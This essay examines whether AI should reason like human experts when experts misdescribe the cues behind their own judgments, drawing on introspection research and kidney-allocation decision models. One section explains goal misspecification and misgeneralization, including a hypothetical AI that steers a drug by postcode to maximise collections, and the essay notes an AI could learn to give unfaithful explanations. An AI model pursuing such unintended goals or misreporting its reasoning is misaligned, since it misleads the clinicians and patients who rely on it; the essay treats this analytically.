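# Should Trustworthy AI Reason Like Human Experts When Experts Misreport Their Own Cues?

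## What it means for an AI to match an expert's reasoning

An AI is cognitively aligned with its user if it reaches decisions by similar reasoning and reports that reasoning truthfully. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some people will let an AI make important decisions for them, such as which patient receives a kidney, only if it is cognitively aligned. To build such an AI, developers have to find out how its user reasons. The obvious way is to ask, but experts' accounts of their own judgments often don't match the judgments themselves, as psychologists have found in more than sixty years of comparing the two.

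Suppose a family doctor says that a family history of heart disease guides their decisions about prescribing a cholesterol-lowering drug. Yet across a hundred patients, the doctor prescribes it almost as readily to people without that history as to people with it. Evans, Harries and colleagues reported this pattern among British doctors in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995). If a clinic orders an AI that must "reason like the doctor", its developers could meet that requirement either by making family history count, because the doctor says it does, or by leaving it out, because the doctor in effect leaves it out.

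### Three meanings of "the expert's reasoning"

A cue is a piece of information, such as a cholesterol level or a shadow on an X-ray, that could affect a judgment, whether or not anybody uses it.

Stated cues are the cues a person says they used and the weight they say they gave each one. A researcher can collect them by asking the doctor to rate every cue from 0 to 10, as Evans and colleagues did, or to divide 100 points among the cues, as Hoffman did in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Used cues are the cues that changed the person's judgments. A researcher finds them by varying or measuring the cues over many cases and checking which ones the judgments change with. Self-insight is how closely a person's stated cues agree with their used cues. The doctor above has little self-insight about family history.

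Endorsed reasoning is the way a person, after reflection, thinks a judgment ought to be made. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow this reasoning, and give the example of a hiring manager who values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour degrees from elite universities. When a doctor states a cue, such as "family history guided me", past prescriptions could show that the claim is false. They cannot refute "family history ought to guide me", because that is a standard for making the decision and not a claim about what happened. The standard may still be a poor one, and Keswani and colleagues note that people may not know at first how they want to decide.

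An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the doctor's decisions work like a points system, in which each cue that is present adds or subtracts points and the doctor prescribes the drug if the total is 6 or more. The doctor says smoking makes no difference, but in practice tends to refuse smokers. On reflection, the doctor thinks smokers need the drug more because they are at higher risk.

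| Cue | Stated weight | Used weight | Endorsed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | +4 | +6 | +4 |
| Family history of heart disease | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| Patient smokes | 0 | −3 | +4 |

Three developers could each build an AI on a different column, and each AI would match the doctor exactly in one sense but not in the other two. For a patient whose only cue is high cholesterol, the totals are 4, 6 and 4, so only the AI with the used weights prescribes. If the patient also smokes, the totals are 4, 3 and 8, so only the AI with the endorsed weights prescribes. If the patient has a family history as well, the AI with the used weights is the only one that does not prescribe.

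Cognitive alignment also requires faithful explanations, meaning ones that name what actually produced a decision. If developers train an AI on both the doctor's decisions and the doctor's explanations, it may learn to turn smokers away while citing family history. That AI would closely resemble the doctor but would not meet the definition of cognitive alignment, because its explanations would be as wrong as the doctor's.

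### How deep the match should go

After picking a column, the developers must decide how much of it to reproduce. The minimum is for the AI to give the same answers as the doctor. Under the used weights, high cholesterol alone reaches 6 points, family history adds a point that never changes the outcome, and smoking brings every total below the threshold for prescribing. So the doctor prescribes exactly when cholesterol is high and the patient does not smoke. An AI with that two-part rule gives the doctor's answer for all eight combinations of the three cues without using family history.

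This AI fails if it must use the same cues as the doctor, because family history slightly affects the doctor's judgment. A researcher would see this effect if the doctor rated the likelihood of prescribing instead of answering yes or no. A stricter standard requires the same weights, so each cue must move the AI's judgment as far as it moves the doctor's. The strictest standard requires the same steps, meaning the same operations in the same order.

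Knowing how much weight an expert gives each cue is not enough to know what steps the expert takes to combine them. Hoffman showed this with two formulas for combining cues X and Y. One is X + Y, and the other is the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. For positive numbers they give the same result, although the first only adds while the second also squares, multiplies and takes a root. If either formula predicted a clinician's judgments perfectly, so would the other, and we could not tell from the judgments which formula, if either, resembled the clinician's thinking. Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic" representations, a term from mineralogy, where minerals such as calcite and aragonite have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

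Cognitive scientists call the two ends of this scale weak and strong equivalence. According to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program, could pass for a human therapist by fitting people's sentences into templates, so it was at best weakly equivalent to one.

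To infer a person's reasoning procedure, researchers look at side effects such as timing and errors. Suppose a person memorises a short list and then says whether a given item was on it. They might check the whole list every time, or stop when they reach the item. Both searches give the same answers. But as the list grows, the time for a "yes" should rise only half as fast if the search stops early, because on average it covers half the list. Such evidence is harder to collect for a doctor's diagnosis.

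Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply to AI a related scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Showing that two systems solve the same problem does not establish that they match at the other two levels, a point that critics of using language models to model the human mind made again in the exchange recorded in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). AI cannot match an expert's machinery, since brains run on neurons and AI runs on digital chips. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, add that nobody can establish that a machine shares the building blocks of human thought without a dependable account of what they are.

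Supporters of cognitive alignment have not settled on one level. Keswani and colleagues suggest focusing on the factors that people consciously weigh in a particular decision, which points to matching cues and weights. But they also say that someone who decides by thresholds may reject an AI that adds up scores, which is an objection to the AI's steps.

### How experts misreport, and why it is not lying

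An expert misreports when their account of a judgment differs from how they made it. The doctor in the table does so in several ways. They give family history a large role, which comes close to naming an unused cue. They omit a cue they use by saying that smoking makes no difference, and they misjudge a weight by rating cholesterol at 4 when it carries 6. The doctor may also describe the wrong strategy, claiming to weigh all the risks together but deciding every smoker's case from the smoking record alone.

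Mistakes about weights and mistakes about strategy can occur separately. A person might know that cholesterol matters most and still be wrong about how they combine it with the other factors. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* therefore treats the two as separate questions.

None of this amounts to lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone else something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. By this definition, a doctor who sincerely but wrongly says that family history guides the prescriptions is not lying, but one who knows about the refusals and says "smoking makes no difference" to hide them is. Someone who unintentionally drifts towards the answer the listener seems to want falls between these two cases.

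The difference matters in practice because a promise of anonymity might persuade a doctor to reveal cues they are hiding, but it will not help a doctor who does not know which cues they use.

### Why an AI might use cues that experts do not

An AI diverges from human experts when it uses different cues or steps. If a doctor claims to rely on family history but gives it almost no weight in practice, an AI that also gives it almost no weight only seems to diverge. Anyone who checks the AI against the doctor's stated cues alone will blame it for an error in the doctor's account.

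Real divergence has at least three possible explanations, and the same behaviour can fit all of them. Suppose an AI relies on the patient's postcode, which no doctor at the clinic considers, and recommends the drug more often to people from one district.

Perhaps the hospital that supplied the training records runs a heart clinic in that district, so the records include an unusual number of heart patients from there. The postcode is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels,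 since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on pictures with this layout, so testing which one the network has learned requires pictures with the shapes in new places and sizes.

As Bell and Wang point out, no rule holds under every conceivable change of conditions, so whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where people intend to use the AI.

Or perhaps people in the district breathe dirtier air, which raises their risk of heart disease, and the doctors have never thought to ask where their patients live. In that case the AI has found a valid cue that experts miss. The postcode doesn't cause heart disease, but a cue can be dependable without being a cause. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight, which a person could use to predict the tides fairly well because the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night.

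Bell and Wang also find that researchers call a cue "spurious" for different reasons: it seems irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. Only failure on new data makes a cue a shortcut in the sense above. An unfamiliar cue may still work on new data, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance rather than copy the human rule. Familiar cues can also fail. A doctor who trained at the hospital with the heart clinic might keep using the postcode rule in another town, and an AI that copied this doctor would match the doctor's reasoning and make the same mistakes.

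The remaining explanation is misalignment, which means that an AI pursues a goal its developers or users didn't intend. Perhaps the developers rewarded the AI for every prescription a patient collected, and people in this district collect more of theirs. The postcode may then predict collection accurately in every city where anyone tests it. But the AI would still be directing the drug to people who will pick it up, when the clinic wanted it to go to people who need it.

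*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. The other route to misalignment it describes is goal misgeneralization, in which the objective is right but the AI still learns the wrong goal. The standard example is a video-game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent learns to go to the end of the level, and it still goes there when the coin is somewhere else.

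A shortcut is an error of learning and need not involve a wrong goal. In the heart-clinic story, the AI still estimates heart disease, but from bad evidence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats goal misgeneralization as one kind of failure to generalize, in which a system keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. This definition concerns behaviour and does not assume that the system wants anything. A network that sorts stars and moons by position, and drops to guessing when the shapes move, does not meet it.

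The coin example shows that the categories can overlap. In training, the end of the level predicted the reward, much as the postcode predicted heart disease, and the agent learned to pursue that unreliable cue as its goal.

The two faults also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are good. A better model of the world will probably make the agent less clumsy in new conditions. But if its model of good outcomes is wrong, the same improvement lets it pursue the wrong outcomes more competently.

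To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence about the cues that people and machines actually use. They gather it in several ways:

- In choice experiments, they change something that affects people's decisions and then ask for reasons.
- In policy capturing, they infer a person's used cues by fitting a statistical model to that person's judgments on many cases.
- With eye-tracking, they record where experts look, in what order and for how long.
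- In protocol analysis, they study reasoning through what people say while, or just after, doing a task.
- To test an AI's account of itself, they alter a cue and check whether the model's chain of thought, the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers, mentions the cue that changed the answer.
- In training experiments, they push a model towards human cues and measure what happens to its performance.
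- With medical imaging models, they look for the cues behind a diagnosis and test them on patients from other hospitals.
- In games and mathematics, they study systems that outperform experts, because the final score or a checked proof can show that an unfamiliar method works.

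## The argument that AI should reason like the people it serves

Keswani and colleagues argue that when a decision is important and the available systems are about equally accurate, many people want an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information. Their small survey suggests the same. But they expect that many people won't mind unfamiliar reasoning in an AI that predicts the weather or debugs code, and they accept that a dramatic advantage in accuracy could be reason enough to choose an AI whose reasoning is unfamiliar.

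The condition about time and information means that the AI shouldn't copy everything its user does. A doctor choosing which patient receives a kidney might want the AI to decide as the doctor would when calm and rested, not as the doctor does at the end of a night shift.

Much of their argument concerns foreseeing mistakes, and that part comes down to three premises:

1. To rely on an AI in an important decision, users must be able to foresee where it will fail.
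2. Users can foresee the failures of familiar reasoning more easily than those of unfamiliar reasoning.
3. Users can convey how they reason well enough for developers to build an AI that reasons the same way.

If all three are true, developers can make an AI safer to rely on by matching its reasoning to its users' reasoning.

Premise 1 is plausible, but people can also learn from a tool's record where it fails. A hospital that knows its AI misses fractures in small children can send their X-rays to a radiologist, even if it doesn't know why the AI misses the fractures.

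The evidence for premise 2 is indirect. Keswani and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether people find explanations easier to understand when the reasoning is familiar. They rely instead on evidence that people tend to interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting one's own perspective aside takes effort. Even if the premise is true, people who can predict an AI's decisions may not notice when those decisions are wrong. If an AI reasons from the same mistaken assumption about smokers as a doctor does, the doctor will predict its decisions about smokers very well and see nothing wrong with them.

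An AI's reasoning doesn't have to match its user's exactly. Keswani and colleagues cite interviews with military medics, who have to decide how much personal risk to take to reach a casualty. The medics were willing to delegate such decisions to colleagues somewhat bolder or more cautious than themselves. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put their own group first. An AI could therefore weigh some cues differently from its user and still be acceptable, while using a single forbidden cue might rule it out.

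### What misreporting does to the argument

The evidence that experts misreport their cues threatens premise 3, that users can convey how they reason. It also causes a problem for premise 2. The doctor from the points table tends to refuse smokers the drug without realising it. Suppose developers build an AI on the weights the doctor actually uses. The AI will turn down some smokers, as the doctor would have done, but the doctor will expect it to recommend the drug because the stated weights favour doing so. This AI would copy the doctor's decisions accurately and still keep surprising the doctor, while an AI built on the stated weights would seem familiar and be easy to predict. So an AI can be like its user without seeming familiar, and the argument needs it to be both.

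Keswani and colleagues know that people misdescribe their reasoning, and they have three replies. One is to combine self-reports with other measures. Researchers could hide the facts of a case behind panels and record which panels a person opens first or returns to. They could also track the person's eye movements, or vary the cues the person called important and see whether the person's choices change accordingly. The more these measures agree, the more confident researchers can be about how the person thinks.

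Agreement between measures is strong evidence only if they don't share the same faults. A doctor might open the family history first, look at it for a long time, and mention it afterwards, but prescribe the same drug whatever it contains. All three measures would wrongly suggest that the doctor uses the family history, and only varying it would show the error. Keswani and colleagues leave open which combination of measures works best.

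Keswani and colleagues also suggest showing users the conflicts. Software could learn a simple model from a person's choices and display it, for instance as a curve of how the decision changes with one cue while the others stay fixed. If the curve contradicts what the person said, the software would prompt them to explain why and to choose whether to change the model or the decision. They admit that there is little evidence on how to do this well. Explaining the conflict requires another self-report, which may be no better than the last. Asking which to change is safer, because the user answers by making a decision and does not have to remember or detect anything.

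Their strongest reply is that the AI should aim at reasoning the doctor would endorse. The doctor then has to work out, perhaps with help, how prescriptions ought to be made, but doesn't need to know how past ones were made. This weaker version of premise 3 is compatible with most of the evidence on misreporting. However, past decisions are no longer a straightforward test of the AI, because the doctor may disown some of them. The main remaining check is whether the doctor approves of the AI's reasoning.

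### A model that learns a person's rules from their choices

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build a model closer to human reasoning than the usual statistical ones. The model covers choices between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and works in two steps.

In the first step, a person applies an editing rule to each cue. The rule might turn the number of dependents into "none" or "some", drop a cue, or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. How the person edits one cue can depend on the value of another. In the second step, the person combines the edited cues into a choice. They might count how many cues favour each patient, or go by the most important cue on which the patients differ.

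One of the artificial decision-makers in the study follows a rule of this kind. It gives a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. The table applies this rule to an invented pair of patients. The last column shows a cruder rule that skips the editing and, on each factor, gives a point to the patient with the higher number.

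| Cue | Patient A | Patient B | Points with editing (A–B) | Points without editing (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 12 | 9 | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| Dependents | 1 | 3 | 1–1 | 0–1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 5 | 0–0 | 0–1 |
| Total | | | 2–1 | 1–2 |

With editing, A leads by one point. The artificial decision-maker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this lead and picks A if the result is above zero, which happens about 84% of the time. Without editing, and with the same noise, it would pick A about 16% of the time. Both rules use the same three cues, so knowing which cues a person uses would not be enough to predict which patient they would choose.

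To learn such rules from data, Cousins and colleagues give every value of every cue a score. They add up the differences between the two patients' scores and convert the sum into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + … )

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first cue, h₁ is the editing rule for that cue, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50%. Cousins and colleagues prove that this form follows from a few assumptions about the person choosing. Swapping the order of the options must not change the choice. The chance of choosing A over C must follow from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. And the effect of changing two cues together must follow from the effects of changing each one alone, although a looser version of the model lets some cues change how the others count. (There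 is also a technical condition, that every probability strictly between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair.)

They tested the model on kidney choices that 55 people had made in two earlier studies, an average of more than 300 each. For each person, the model learned from 70% of the choices and predicted the rest. It got 90% right in both studies. Logistic regression, a standard method that here gives each cue one fixed weight and adds up the results, got 90% and 89%. For five artificial decision-makers, the model got 89% right and logistic regression got 85%.

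These figures show no large loss of accuracy from cognitive alignment, at least in this task, which answers one objection to it. But because the models nearly tied, accuracy can't show whether the 55 people really edit and then combine, which is Hoffman's problem again. For one participant, the model's curves suggested that having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were, and that extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. That description is more interesting than a list of weights, but the model predicted this person's choices only slightly better than logistic regression did (78% against 76%), a difference well within the variation between test runs.

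The artificial decision-makers provide better evidence because the researchers wrote the rules and could check whether the model recovered them. For the decision-maker in the table, the model recovered both thresholds, one at having any dependents and one at six years of waiting. So the method can recover a rule of this type when one exists. Cousins and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people would recognise the learned rules as their own.

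The model relies on people's choices, which avoids much of the trouble with self-reports but not all of it, because the decision to look for thresholds and point-counting came partly from interviews in which people described how they would allocate kidneys. The model also blurs the line between used and endorsed reasoning. Cousins and colleagues regard their assumptions as describing how a person would ideally choose, and they note that real people sometimes break them. They raise but don't settle the question of whether a model that rules out such lapses matches how people decide or a tidier version of it.

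### Why not just trust the AI that performs best?

Korteling and colleagues (2021), whom Keswani and colleagues quote as opponents, hold that "trust in AI should be primarily based on its objective performance". The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view for medicine in 2019. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, London values accuracy above explainability and argues that only this ranking fits the aims of evidence-based medicine, which judges treatments by their results. The review found no consensus among the publications, and no trend towards either side over the six years they span.

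Performance is a good answer to premise 1 when the test resembles the setting where people will use the AI. If an AI has read ten thousand scans from a hospital's own patients and later biopsies have confirmed its readings, the hospital has a fair idea of how often it fails and perhaps for which patients. The answer is weaker when conditions change. The postcode AI from the heart-clinic example would score well on records from the same hospital, but a clinic in another town couldn't tell from that score that the AI might fail there. Someone who knew which cues it used might have predicted the problem. This is a reason to find out which cues an AI uses, but it doesn't require them to be the ones a doctor would use.

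Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy matters most or nearly so, but reply that some people will still want an AI that thinks like them and that the field should be able to build one. Korteling and colleagues could accept this modest claim without changing their minds about what trust should rest on.

### Is it a double standard?

If doctors can't say accurately how they reach their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand that machines do. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this complaint about proposals to regulate AI. They object, for example, to a UK House of Lords committee's 2018 statement that nobody should deploy an AI with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Human judges don't meet that standard. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness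 was believable, and a judge's stated reasons may conceal motives the judge is hardly aware of. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose experiments Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues still want AI to give explanations, but everyday ones. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice without an account of what happened in her brain. Similarly, an insurer's AI could show a driver which factors counted most, or that driving less at night would have earned the cheapest rate. They concede that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if AI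 became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor sent it the wrong angle. In everyday terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high. This description is true but almost useless, because the remedy lay in the design, which depended heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design, but nobody can yet do the same for a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are responsible for the machines they design in a way that they aren't for how other people's minds work.

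Their other argument is about systems whose workings have no everyday explanation. A network that finds dogs in photographs might rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that matches nothing people have a word for. A second program could offer a rough translation, but nobody could check its accuracy without knowing what the combination means.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and machines may be equally opaque but argues that this is not what matters. The hidden parts of human judgment are fairly similar from one person to the next, and we have long experience of what they lead to, whereas those of AI systems vary with their data and goals, change quickly, and could produce kinds of mistakes or prejudice that no human has shown. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes the related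 argument that even when people can't give their own reasons, others can often work them out from the habits and social norms around them.

Giving a reason can also change how a person decides later. A recruiter who says "I rejected her because she lacked experience" will face questions if the next person hired has none. To avoid them, the recruiter may start to treat experience as decisive, which makes the explanation true from then on. A program that writes explanations for a separate AI usually doesn't affect that AI's later decisions. This is an advantage of human reasons, but it depends on somebody noticing the inconsistency. The doctor from the points table could go on for years citing family history as a reason, because nobody compares a hundred prescriptions at once.

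Most of this debate concerns how open an AI should be about its reasoning, but cognitive alignment also requires the AI to reason like the people it serves. The investigators of the Boeing crash needed to know about the sensor, and would have gained little if the software had reasoned like a pilot. The better arguments for a double standard therefore support the truthful reporting that Keswani and colleagues want, but offer much weaker support for the similar reasoning they also want.

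### Moral choices and diagnoses

The case for similar reasoning looks stronger when no later event can show who was right. If an AI and a radiologist disagree about a lump, a biopsy can often settle the question, and after enough biopsies the hospital will know whom to believe, even if the AI relies on strange cues. But if an AI and a doctor disagree about whether a kidney should go to a young parent or to someone who has waited longer, no test can settle it. Cousins and colleagues argue that because kidney allocation has no "ground truth" to test the model against, the user has to understand and judge the process itself.

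A diagnosis is accurate if it matches the patient's disease, but in the study of 55 people, an "accurate" kidney choice only had to match what that person chose. Two AIs could agree with a doctor on every past case and disagree with each other on the next, and the doctor could tell which one was applying the doctor's standards only by looking at their reasoning. Some people also want moral decisions made on their behalf to rest on the right reasons, as Keswani and colleagues note, and an AI that relies on irrelevant cues can't meet that demand even if it reaches the same answer.

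Misreporting does less harm to the argument in these cases too. A doctor who says that a patient's drinking should not count can disown past choices in which it did. But if the doctor says that a certain shadow should not count as a sign of cancer, biopsies can show that the claim is wrong.

But the lack of an outcome test also protects bad standards. A doctor might sincerely endorse putting their own group first, and no follow-up data would refute that. It is also unclear whose reasoning the AI should match. The doctor is the user, but the patients' lives depend on the decision, and a patient who is denied the kidney is owed a better justification than that the AI reasons like the doctor. Muralidharan and Savulescu propose aiming to show why an algorithm's decision is correct, which may fit this case better than openness about its inner workings. For a kidney, that would mean appealing to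 standards that the patients could also accept.

Most decisions involve both factual and moral questions. How many years a patient will gain from a kidney is a factual question, and an AI could answer it using whatever cues predict survival, as long as someone tests it on later patients. How much weight to give those years relative to a long wait is a moral question, and there is a good case for having the AI reason about it in ways that people endorse. Diagnosis also involves a moral question, since someone must decide how small a risk of cancer justifies a biopsy.

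Dividing the work this way would let an AI exceed its users' knowledge without replacing their values, but knowledge and values don't always stay separate. Suppose postcode predicts survival after a transplant because people in poor districts receive worse care afterwards. Postcode would be a valid predictor, but using it would steer kidneys away from the poor. Many people would forbid it for the same reason they would forbid using ethnicity, even if the predictions became less accurate.

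## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Researchers can test whether people know which cues they use by changing something that affects a choice and then asking people why they chose as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described the best-known experiments of this kind and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments.

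Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know better than anyone else what they feel, what they plan and what they are paying attention to. But they argued that people are aware of the results of their thinking and cannot observe the process that led to them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, for example, but have no idea how they retrieved it.

People can still answer when asked why they enjoyed a party. Nisbett and Wilson think they work out the answer much as a stranger would, by considering what would plausibly cause such a feeling, using beliefs that most people in their culture share. Someone who says "I liked the people there" may have thought about why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and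 wrong otherwise.

### The stockings and other experiments

In the most famous experiment, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected it, nearly everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question.

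People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched it without the noise.

In another experiment, people mistook an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most who saw the cold version found the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these traits had made them like the teacher less. But the traits were essentially the same in both versions, and most students who saw the friendly version found them attractive, so the irritation came from the teacher's coldness.

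These experiments show that people make such mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the experiments did not prove that people could never be accurate.

### Do people know more than an outsider could guess?

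When someone explains a choice correctly, they may have observed their own thinking or just guessed well. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of outside observers to distinguish these two possibilities.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would be meeting the reader, as far as the reader knew. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the facts had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered only general questions, such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked that person.

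The table shows how well the readers' reports matched the real effects of the five facts, and how well they matched the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
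| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed these effects just as well (0.98). On the other three qualities, the readers and observers largely agreed, but both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared beliefs. People expect good academic results to make a person seem intelligent, but few suspect that they rate someone more kindly because they are about to meet her.

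This test has two weaknesses. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fact, so it would hide a reader who understood her own ratings unusually well. And even if readers and observers are equally accurate, they may have reached their answers in different ways. A reader could remember noticing the applicant's degree and thinking "she must be clever", while an observer guessed that readers would think this. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also deny that similar answers show that people lack access to their own thought processes, and call tests that rely on this inference confounded.

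### What the critics objected to

Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. They also objected that nothing could prove the original claim false. Nisbett and Wilson treat wrong explanations as a sign that people lack access, and correct ones as good guesses. Even when people explain themselves better than observers do, Nisbett and Wilson can attribute this to people knowing private facts about themselves, such as that they have always hated being slapped on the back by strangers.

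Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that keeps people from identifying them. In the film experiment, for example, the researchers discovered that the noise had no effect by comparing two audiences. Each student had been in only one audience and could not make that comparison. This makes the students' mistake easier to forgive, but their reports are no more useful to a developer who needs to know whether the noise mattered.

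In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks develop an objection to the stocking study that Smith and Miller first made. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before, the shopper will end up with the last pair, because the pairs are identical and none seems worse. Position sets the order in which such a shopper sees the stockings, but the shopper is judging quality and is right to say so. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show that the shoppers lacked insight, the researchers should have asked them whether they had compared the pairs in sequence.

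This defends the shoppers well but helps a developer less. Moving a pair of stockings changed how likely people were to choose it, so the shoppers used position as a cue, and none of them said so. An AI built to "choose the best quality", as the shoppers described it, would have no reason to favour the pair on the right and would not reproduce their choices. To reproduce them, the developer would have to learn the shoppers' rule and the order in which they looked, or discover the effect by rearranging the stockings.

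*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection in a similar way. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings for quality without knowing why the last pair seemed best. The article also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back on a decision for introspection. If so, a shopper who wrongly explains a choice after making it has not necessarily introspected wrongly. But developers usually have to ask for explanations afterwards, and they want to learn which cues caused the decision, so they would face the same problem even if introspection, in this narrow sense, were perfectly reliable.

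Newell and Shanks go further and say there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences in any of the main areas of decision research they reviewed. They think researchers have often asked about the wrong thing, asked too late, or given people too few reminders of what they had seen. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the quality of the evidence depends on the quality of the questions, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

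### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, studied what they call choice blindness. An experimenter shows someone photographs of two women's faces and asks which is more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to swap the photographs, then shows the person the face they turned down and asks why they chose it. In the team's first study, published in 2005, people detected at most 26% of the swaps. In their next study, 80 people made 15 choices each, with four seconds to consider each pair, and detected 27.5% of the swaps.

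People who missed a swap readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One said the woman looked kind and was like a good friend, and another said "I like big eyes". Johansson and colleagues compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices. They expected people to sound less certain, less specific and less emotional after a missed swap, so they counted things like hedging words, pauses, nouns and adjectives.

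The two kinds of explanation were almost indistinguishable. The only significant differences in word counts came from conversations in which the interviewer encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. In those conversations, people explaining real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9% of their words, against 7.8%) and positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and the researchers made about fifty comparisons, so they could expect about two to look significant by chance.

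The safer conclusion is that we can't tell whether an explanation is true from how fluent or detailed it is. People may also make up the reasons they give for their real choices, but this is less certain, because in both cases the person has a photograph in front of them and may simply describe what is attractive about it. Someone who really did choose a face for its eyes would then sound just like someone inventing a reason.

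It is also unclear how many people were fooled. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped the pictures on 8 of 30 trials. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84% of the swaps and rarely said a pair had been swapped when it hadn't. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, but they later identified about as many as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

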